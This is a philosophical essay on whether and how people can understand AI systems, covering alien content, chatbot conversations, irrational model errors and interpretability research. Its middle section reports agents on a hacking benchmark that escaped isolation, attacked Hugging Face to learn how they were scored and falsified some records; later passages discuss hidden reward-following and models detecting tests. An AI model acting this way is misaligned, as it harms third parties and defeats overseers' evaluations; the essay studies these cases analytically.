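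### English words with other meanings

Cappelen and Dever are willing to grant models a full mental life, but this does not commit them to thinking that we know what models mean. In an earlier paper they were more cautious about mental life too, and suggested that familiar AI systems probably have nothing like desires. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) argues that a system could have alien content, meaning content that humans do not or cannot express.

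They describe a community where people have started to die younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, court rulings and traffic logs, and finds a common factor. The system classes some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent spell of high pressure as instances of it. The factor might be an unnamed disease that we could soon name, or it might cut across "disease", "weather" and every other category we have. A system that prints "Lucie is high risk" need not mean that Lucie is high risk, since it could be using our words to express contents of its own.

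Eklund sorts their examples by how far they depart from human language. The mildest are like Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before a certain date, or else blue. Eklund does not count such a word as truly alien because it is still a predicate, even if we might never use it. A more alien language could have no names or predicates, only other parts of speech. One further still from ours might have nothing that is true or false, and consist instead of something like instructions for adjusting probabilities.

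Davidson doubted that we could make sense of a language nobody could translate. Cappelen and Dever reply that we might recognise some activity as intelligent sorting yet find that none of our categories sort things in the same way. Radical interpretation might also be impossible to begin, because it needs a subject with beliefs and desires.

They think we could still communicate with such a system, and suggest two ways. In *bridging*, we find a content of ours that has a similar function. "Ouch" expresses pain without reporting it, so "I am in pain" is not a translation, but a listener who treats it as one will still understand well enough. The interpreter is knowingly using external projection. In *integration*, we acquire the alien content ourselves by joining the system's linguistic practice and using the new word as the system does. This is the kind of participation that premise 3 requires,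 and if it is possible, premise 4 is false even for alien content. But integration could happen without real understanding. Doctors might learn to apply the new word to exactly the cases the system picks out, by checking with the system each time, and have no idea what the cases have in common.

Alien content of this kind seems less plausible in a chatbot's ordinary English than in its internal states, or in a system that searches raw data and has few words to report with. A single output such as "high risk" allows many strange readings. But a chatbot produces millions of sentences in which "widow" appears beside "funeral", "pension" and "remarried", and a strange reading would have to fit all of them. The chatbot's training also pushes it towards using words as people do.

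Cappelen and Dever also ask what shared ways of life contribute to meaning. They think existing theories in metasemantics, the study of what makes words mean what they do, rely too much on features peculiar to humans. Even if a system has no desires for an interpreter to start from, people built it to satisfy *their* desires, and Cappelen and Dever suggest that we may be able to interpret it through its relations to us. "High risk" on a bank's screen would then owe its meaning partly to loans, defaults and the people who act on the warning. Human life could help to fix what an output means even if the system has no life of its own, but it would not follow that the output means this *to the system*, which is what comprehension requires.

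### A friend's bad suggestion

In *Alone Together*, the philosopher Ondřej Beran (2026) describes running into the limits of a shared language with ChatGPT. He asked it for songs with a quality he calls "melancholic euphoria", such as Stereolab's "Pack Yr Romantic Mind". ChatGPT described the song as combining upbeat elements with haunting undertones, and recommended others that mostly seemed to miss the point, such as Radiohead's "Karma Police". Later versions made fewer odd suggestions, but the good ones were usually songs he already knew.

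Beran came to doubt his own question. Wittgenstein imagines a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation, which he cannot define or point to. Like Winch's lone user of the word "regular", the man has no way of being wrong. Beran could not define melancholic euphoria either, and perhaps no answer would have satisfied him.

Yet Beran has the same vague conversation with friends, and it works. When a friend suggests something hopeless, Beran laughs at him and they play another record, and now and then they find a song they agree is exactly right. When the chatbot suggests something equally hopeless, he waves it away and soon stops trying. He thinks the difference is trust, meaning a feature of how people deal with each other rather than a feeling. Friends take it for granted that each is trying to make sense to the other. A chatbot can produce the words "please be more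 specific", but Beran does not experience them as someone urging him to do anything. He compares prompting it to say them to Wittgenstein's example of buying several copies of the same newspaper to check that a report is true.

Wittgenstein wrote that his attitude towards another person was an attitude towards a soul, not merely an *opinion* that the person had one. Williams (2025), in a paper on people who grieve for chatbots, argues that relating to a chatbot as a person is only a derivative case of this attitude, "parasitic" on the human one. Beran says that some of his own remarks come close to this view, but he leaves more open. He writes that *we* still lack the concepts and imagination for such an attitude towards chatbots. If people can build trust with chatbots, he thinks these conversations might come to resemble human ones in important respects.

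The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *What Should We Do About Chatbots?* suggests that skill with words is not enough to create fellowship between us and artificial entities, while animals seem to share partly in that fellowship. People still feel a fellowship with chatbots. According to *‘Turing Animism’ and the Disenchantment of Social Cognition* (2026), users form bonds with language models even when they know the models have no inner life, because humans evolved to attribute being and moral status to things that are not human. If so, the strength of a user's attachment is evidence about the user, just as the strong sense of life in Lipps's objects was evidence about the viewer.

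A practice can be parasitic and still be a practice. Computer chess depends on people having invented chess, but a computer that moved a rook diagonally would still be breaking the rules, and it can reject our illegal moves. Premise 4 concerns only mutual correction, which does not require trust. In Beran's evenings with friends, however, the standard itself is unfinished, and the people talking have to work out together what would count as a good example. Models did badly there, at least for him. We can't tell how much of this was due to the suggestions themselves, because he always knew who had made them. To test this, a friend could read out the chatbot's list as his own and see whether Beran laughed and reached for another record.

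### When an answer makes no sense

Beran argues that a friend's silly suggestion counts as a silly suggestion because of the habits and institutions around it, and that the same words from a chatbot lack this background. Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, are more hopeful that we can make sense of a model's errors. They ask how impressive models can behave in apparently irrational ways, and point out that social scientists have long struggled with the same puzzle about other cultures, as in the debate over the Azande. They recommend the pragmatic and pluralist approaches that social scientists developed in response. Broadly, a pragmatic approach judges an explanation by what the inquirer needs it for, and a pluralist approach accepts more than one kind of explanation. They argue that these approaches also help us decide when behaviour really is irrational,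 and when we would do better to explain it in non-rational terms.

If a model advises the contestant to switch even though the doors are glass, a charitable interpreter might suppose that it took "glass" for a slip and answered the question it thought the user meant to ask. Evans-Pritchard's critics would approve of her caution, since behaviour that looks like bad reasoning may be good reasoning about something else. But if her reading is right, the model should change its advice when the user writes that the doors really are glass and the prize is in plain view, and it should not make the same mistake in the next conversation.

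Suppose the system apologises, then goes wrong again as soon as the user moves the prize to a ship with three transparent cabins. The famous puzzle appears so often in print that its usual answer overrides small changes in the question, an effect Collins and Thorne call overshadowing. This accounts for the pattern, whereas no belief about doors or cabins makes sense of it. The explanation gives a cause rather than a reason. We explain people in the same way when they write last year's date in January, without looking for a purpose behind the mistake.

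An interpreter can accept a non-rational explanation of one answer without having to explain every answer that way. Cappelen and Dever would insist on this, since they think strange errors are as compatible with having a mind as strange virtues are.

The errors may not be so strange. *Zande Sorites* proposes that Evans-Pritchard understood the Azande so well because he shared their core irrationality and could therefore simulate their thinking. Many people asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Anyone who has made this mistake has some idea from experience of how a person can give a familiar answer before taking in the question properly. But this is an analogy between patterns of error, and the mechanisms behind them may have little in common.

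### What did the agents want?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models set up to carry out long tasks by themselves, on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a target program and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The agents should have been isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages on a shared board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

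In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents' attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". People might naturally guess instead that the agents wanted the answers, like students who break into an office the night before an exam. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

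Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the benchmark, and many were already confident of this, so there was no proper solution for them to steal. They didn't need the flags either, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They held back because they had gathered from the published description of the benchmark that the scorer would read the record of what they had done and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag by the wrong route. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned". They hoped that records of other test runs, held at Hugging Face, would show how the scorer worked.

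The belief was false. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented the check, and the agents could have submitted their flags at once. Someone who knew only the true situation would find the effort pointless. The investigators had to do what Collingwood asked of the historian and set aside what the agents did not know.

Their reading rests on what the agents did as well as what they wrote about their motives. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task. This warning would be unusual from agents who simply wanted the answers, but it makes sense if they believed an examiner would check how the answers were obtained. Agents who considered themselves poisoned also joined experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, to gather information for the others.

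Other readings still fit part of the evidence. An agent with a solvable task might have welcomed a solution to copy. Many may have joined mainly because the others had. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly took part, and the investigators mention a general inclination to help "peers". Individual members may not have been motivated by the collective's purpose. One agent refused altogether, in a passage that a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* singled out for praise on the forum LessWrong. The agent had noticed that another agent was probably behind the activity, and called the activity malicious.

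A causal explanation is possible too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants outside researchers to find out whether such misbehaviour goes back to particular training runs, which was outside the scope of this inquiry. Tracing the misbehaviour to training would not automatically rule out explaining it by the agents' reasons. A man's upbringing can explain why he cares so much about money, and money can still be his reason for working. But the agents' reasons would no longer explain the misbehaviour if training had simply produced a habit of attacking anything within reach, regardless of what the agent believed about the scorer.

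The investigators describe several weaknesses in their evidence. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable, so models were largely interpreting models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning. Agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though the cases the investigators found were small tests. However, the agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning, which is some reason to think they did not write it to deceive the scorer.

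I would call the result comprehension on the narrow question of why the agents wanted those records, though it is limited and still open to correction.

The reading uses the agents' own distinction between poisoned and unpoisoned, and it identifies something they treated as a mistake and warned each other about. The engineer who labelled the loggers' shout had no comparable evidence. It also helps that people know from their own experience what it is to cheat in a test and worry about how the examiner will mark it. Premise 4 is hard to maintain for an activity that the agents adopted from us.

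Other parts of the same transcripts make it easy to project feelings onto the agents. When one agent found the board, it wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and the investigators say that agents often expressed great excitement. An excited person would use these words, but a model trained on human writing could produce them whether or not anything in it resembled excitement. The scorer explains the warnings and the ruined runs, and adding excitement to that explanation accounts for nothing else the agents did.

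Weber would have looked for a comparison. Researchers could run the same agents again, with a replica in place of Hugging Face, and convince half of them that the scorer checks only the flag. If the investigators are right, those agents should submit their flags and leave the replica alone. If they attack it as often as the other half do, their belief about the marking did not motivate the attacks. But Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

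## Reading an AI system's internal states

Wijk and colleagues had to infer the agents' goals from what they did and wrote. A developer can also examine the computation behind a model's words, because she has a copy of every number in that computation. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. If it could show what an output means to the model, an interpreter would no longer have to supply a meaning from outside. Wittgenstein remarked that even God could not have seen in our minds whom we were speaking of, which gives some reason to doubt that inspection alone could show this.

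### Finding a feature and naming it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation. Successive layers of the network update this list, and the model uses the final version to predict the next token. A single number in the list usually has several unrelated functions, so researchers look for patterns across many numbers.

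*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. They trained a second network to imitate part of the model's computation using 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at a time. To find out what a feature responds to, a researcher reads passages that activate it. If the passages are all about Texas, she labels the feature "Texas".

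The researchers then traced how features affect one another. They gave the model the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In their diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. The Dallas features also made "Austin" more likely by a more direct route.

The diagram describes the imitation, so the researchers tested the diagram's account on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found using a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

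The researcher introduces a human concept when she labels a feature "Texas". Until then she has only a correlation between a pattern of numbers and some passages, and no one had given the second network the category "US state". She applies her concepts again when she groups several features together and leaves out connections that seem minor. In this report's terms, labelling is external projection, and the intervention tests what she has projected.

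It is a good test, partly because Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels before measuring what the interventions did. But it cannot distinguish "Texas" from other labels that would predict the same results, such as "the state that Austin governs". Quine's linguist had the same problem deciding whether a word meant "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts". Lindsey and colleagues also say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes.

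### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Arithmetic is a useful test because we know the right answers and how schools teach people to find them. The researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see what its addition features respond to. One feature responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at once. One roughly estimates the sum as something near 92. The other computes only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model gets the right answer without carrying the 1.

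The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. They traced the answer it had given in that conversation and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by saying that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to add by a different process.

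The label "6 + 9" also held up outside arithmetic exercises, which was a harder test. The feature was active in texts that seemed unrelated to addition, including citations of scientific papers. In a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it was active just before the year of publication, which the model could compute by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. There would have been no reason to expect the label to apply in a bibliography if it were only a convenient name for something that happens in arithmetic exercises.

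Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They report that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a kind of helix and add by manipulating it with what they call the "Clock" algorithm. The two accounts concern different models, so they need not conflict. They might not conflict even for a single model, since last digits start again after 9 much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. "Looking up a digit" and "turning a hand" could then be two human descriptions of the same calculation.

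### The model's reason for saying 95

Weber used a sum to distinguish two standards for an interpretation, and each account here meets only one of them. The schoolbook method makes the answer intelligible by our norms of calculation, but it is a false account of how the model reached it. The account based on the two paths describes how the model did so, and also suggests which mistakes to expect. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, which is ten too low, whereas a model with the right last digit and a poor estimate could be ten too low or ten too high.

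The model's method is a sensible way to add. A shopkeeper might also combine a rough estimate with the correct last digit, and be able to explain that this works because, if her estimate is less than five away from the true sum, only one number that close to it has the right last digit. The method would then be part of her reason for trusting the answer, and she would stop using it if she found that her estimates were less accurate than she thought. The model showed no such understanding of its own method, since it described a different one when asked. The paths therefore cause its answer, but this experiment doesn't show that they are also its reasons.

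"How did you get 95?" is a different question from "Why is the total 95?" An accountant who sees the total at a glance might answer both by describing how to carry the 1. Her answer would correctly show why the total is 95, but not how she got it. On Schroeder's account, though, a reason has to explain as well as justify, and the model's reply only justifies its answer.

The schoolbook method could still be a standard the model applies. Suppose a user insists that the total is 85, and the model points out that he forgot to carry the 1. Suppose it also does this for other sums, and admits its own mistake when a user finds one by the same method. The model would then be using carrying to check answers, however they were produced. An interpreter would learn this by talking to the model, as a teacher does with a pupil.

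An interpreter could not tell from the two computational paths alone which prediction was correct. When the researchers intervened to make the model predict 1998 instead of 1995, its computation was just as regular. They could call 1998 a mistake because they already knew how to add and how journals number their volumes.

### Chalmers's log of thoughts

The sum concerns a single answer, but people usually want to know what a system believes and what it is trying to do. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that finding concepts inside a model is not enough to show either. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A model that represents a group of people as often being refused loans might believe that this happens, or might have it as a goal.

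To interpret an AI system from its internal states, researchers would have to find its propositional attitudes, which are states such as belief and desire that are directed at something that can be true or false. Chalmers proposes building a "thought logging" system that lists a model's attitudes as they occur. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A more ambitious log would also show which attitudes were the model's reasons for others.

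Chalmers takes the idea from radical interpretation. Davidson restricted his interpreter to behaviour. In a 1974 reply, David Lewis gave the interpreter all the physical facts about a man called Karl and asked how to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from them. Chalmers replaces these with the computational facts about an AI system and relevant facts about its surroundings. Lewis's task was imaginary, since nobody has all the facts about a brain, but researchers can come close to having all the computational facts about a model.

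They also need a principle for inferring attitudes from those facts. According to one family of theories, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so some neurons in the visual system represent edges because they respond to them. According to another, what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. Chalmers notes that philosophers increasingly appeal to both. Both support the label "Texas", because the features respond to text about Texas and steer the model towards its capital, Austin.

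He acknowledges how far existing methods fall short. One method uses a probe, a small program that learns to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. To train it, researchers must already know which statements are true, which is easy for positions in a board game but much harder for most of what people talk about. Another method edits a model's supposed beliefs. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But it did not complete the sentence "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", although a person who believed the tower had moved would almost certainly have made the connection.

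Features have other problems. In one large study of a Claude model, slightly fewer than half of the features seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting. A feature labelled "sycophancy" was active when the model flattered people, but someone can flatter people without having the concept of flattery. Some models write out their reasoning in whole sentences, but these may be false or leave out what mattered. None of the methods deals well with goals or probabilities, and no complete theory explains what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

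To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers allows "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. He grants them even to a thermostat, which represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims at 70. This makes his project easier to begin but less informative about comprehension. A log could list everything a thermostat represents and aims at, but the thermostat itself would still treat nothing as a mistake. To comprehend a model, an interpreter would need the further links in Chalmers's more ambitious log, and evidence that they guide the model as reasons.

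### Testing labels against behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current ways of mapping internal states onto beliefs, desires and intentions are too fragile to establish that a model has them. Researchers typically list the features a belief should have, such as being mostly true, fitting with other beliefs and guiding behaviour, and then look for an internal state with those features. But states of other kinds may have the same features.

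Believing something is different from accepting it for some purpose. A barrister may treat her client as innocent throughout a trial. This assumption fits with everything else she says in court and guides what she does there, so it would pass most of the tests for a belief. We might find out that she doesn't believe it by seeing whether she would hire him to look after her savings. In general, acceptance changes with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one setting to another. A probe that reads a model's activations on a set of true and false sentences cannot detect whether the model believes a sentence or only accepts it.

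Friedman and Duede also worry that researchers find the concepts they set out to look for. Some models trained to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone seem to keep track of the board. The results differ greatly depending on whether researchers classify the squares by colour or by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is. Similarly, a probe for truth may have learned to recognise what experts widely believe, because almost all the true sentences in its training set are ones experts widely believe, and vice versa. One probe trained on affirmative sentences failed on sentences containing "not". Later probes did better, but Friedman and Duede find no consensus that models have beliefs.

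Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Someone who studied only an ostrich feather would never guess that birds fly, or that feathers help them do it. She would first have to see birds flapping their wings. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the conversation, the tools available and what the model has read, then observing what it does. They cite a study in which Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated the question or read about it, both their stated views and their choices often shifted.

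This criticism is more damaging to claims about attitudes than to labels for concepts, because a belief has to show itself in many more ways than a concept does. The "6 + 9" feature had already passed the kind of test Friedman and Duede ask for, since it did the same job in sums and in citations.

Behavioural tests have their own weakness, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge, because a system may behave differently when it detects an observer. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will not reveal this. Some researchers have therefore tried to determine from a model's activations whether it represents its situation as a test.

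### Explanations in plain English

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe a way of turning an activation directly into sentences. They start with two copies of the model they want to interpret. The first receives one activation and writes a short text about it. The second receives only the text and tries to reproduce the activation. The researchers train both copies to make the reproduction as close as possible. The reproductions scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect.

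This training does not reward the text for being true or even readable, so a private code would work just as well if the second copy could decipher it. To check for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the texts and translated them into French. The reproductions became only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The human concepts enter before this training begins. The first copy initially produced nonsense, so the researchers had another Claude model read passages and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained both copies on these descriptions, so the copies learned from the start to describe activations the way people, or models imitating people, describe thoughts.

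One success is hard to explain as projection. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, as though it had decided that the user was a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers, and they later found such examples. The texts had led them to a fact about the training data that they could check without using the method.

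But the texts also contain clearly false claims. For example, a text about a passage on a Korean dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the texts for several neighbouring tokens. The researchers know this because they can check these claims against the passage, but they have no passage to compare with claims about what the model is thinking.

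Researchers can test a text that describes a model's activations by editing it. In one experiment, hidden instructions to Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the texts describing its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those texts, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit didn't tell the model to give odd numbers, so it seems to have changed how the model interpreted its situation. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it in the version of the model that the public uses.

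To find out whether Opus 4.6 recognises tests, researchers collected transcripts from 16 evaluations and used a program to look for texts that described the situation as a test. The program flagged more than 5 per cent of the transcripts in 10 of the evaluations. In 7 of these 10, the model had never said that it suspected a test. For comparison, the program flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for coding, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. When the researchers rewrote the test questions to look more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same.

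This is good evidence that the texts track something relevant, but weaker evidence about how strongly the model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a rate of 20 per cent does not mean that the model believes it is being tested a fifth of the time. They also admit that the first copy might make its own inferences and describe something that is not in the activation.

The researchers say that the model's true belief is unobservable, although they had access to all of its activations. That would be odd if the belief were one of those activations. If believing that one is being tested depends partly on what one would do and say in a range of circumstances, no single activation could *be* the belief, however accurately it was described. In that case, the paper's three kinds of experiment, which changed the setting, the wording and the model's internal state, are the right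 way to find out what the model believes, rather than a substitute for observing the belief directly. Anthropic's public summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is less careful when it says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts".

### Words the model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) presents a second Anthropic method, the Jacobian lens, which doesn't require one model to describe another. Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a small change in an activation would alter the model's tendency to produce each token in its vocabulary, either immediately or later in the text. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to separate what the activation generally disposes the model to say from what it leads to in one context. The lens then gives a ranked list of words for a particular activation.

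In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers. The word lists for its middle layers included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the instruction nor the answer, as well as words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

Gurnee and colleagues report that when they suppress the representations the lens picks out, the model still produces fluent text but does poorly at more complex reasoning. They compare these representations to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available to many brain processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

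The lens removes one opportunity for projection, because no researcher has to read passages and think of a name for the activation. The lens labels it with a word from the model's own vocabulary, based on what the activation tends to make the model output, so in Chalmers's terms the method relies on use.

When "panic" appears in a list, we know that the activation tends to lead to the word "panic", but it is easy to read more into it than that. A calm person writing a thriller might also be in a state that tends to lead to that word. The lens also gives lists of single tokens instead of statements, so it has the problem that Chalmers described with "kill" and "humans". Its results are mostly unintelligible in roughly the first third of the network.

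In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, though they had not trained that behaviour directly. After the training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lists, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the corresponding representations. So these representations affect how the model behaves, as well as what it says when asked. To find out whether "honest" is the right word for them, one would have to test whether they also prevent kinds of dishonesty that the training didn't cover.

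People outside Anthropic have begun to examine this work. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) based their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, on several rounds of discussion with one of the report's authors. The report was still changing at the time, partly in response to their questions. Such criticism is useful, but it does not replicate the experiments. Outsiders can try both methods on models that anyone may download, but for Claude they depend on what Anthropic lets them see.

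A label can therefore be checked against independent evidence, such as the Russian training examples and the dates in the citation, which would have been the same if nobody had looked inside a model. Such evidence can test only some of what the label suggests. Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence when both use human words and the same company's models to interpret and grade the results. None of these checks directly tests whether the model would recognise the label as a correct account of what it was doing.

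### New words for both sides

All these methods describe a model in words that people already had. Chalmers allows that some of a system's attitudes may have contents that neither our sentences nor the system's can express, and that a log of them would need new notation. Cappelen and Dever call this possibility alien content. In 2025, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed that humans and models share new words.

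Suppose researchers find an internal state that is active when a model's answer is accurate but misleading, and also in a few other cases that seem unrelated. They call such answers "brint" and train the model to use the word. Users can then ask for an answer that isn't brint, and the model can warn them when an answer is.

If the researchers alone decide which uses of a word are correct, by looking at the model's internal state and retraining the model whenever its usage doesn't match that state, they have made a finer mapping. That mapping might be very useful, but the retraining would be more like adjusting a thermostat than telling someone that he has misused a word.

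The word "brint" would begin to belong to a practice if users and the model could correct each other's use of it. A user might call an answer brint because it left out the price, and the model might reply that she had mentioned the price herself. A week later, she might make the same objection to the model's use of the word. It would have to be possible for either of them to be wrong, and for other people to point it out.

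A model's agreement with users about how to use a word would be poor evidence that it treats the word as something people can get right or wrong, because developers can train a model to accept whatever users tell it. A better test would be for users to misuse the word deliberately and confidently in cases unlike those in the training. A model that always gave way would have no standard of its own. If it objected to the same misuse from different users, and withdrew the objection when one of them gave it a good reason, it would be treating the word as having correct and incorrect uses.

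The odd cases would reveal the most about what people had understood. If people could recognise these cases only by checking with the model each time, they would have only a detailed record of how it classifies them. But if the model's corrections helped them see what the cases have in common with a misleading answer, so that they could identify new ones themselves and sometimes catch the model's mistakes, they would have learned a concept from it.
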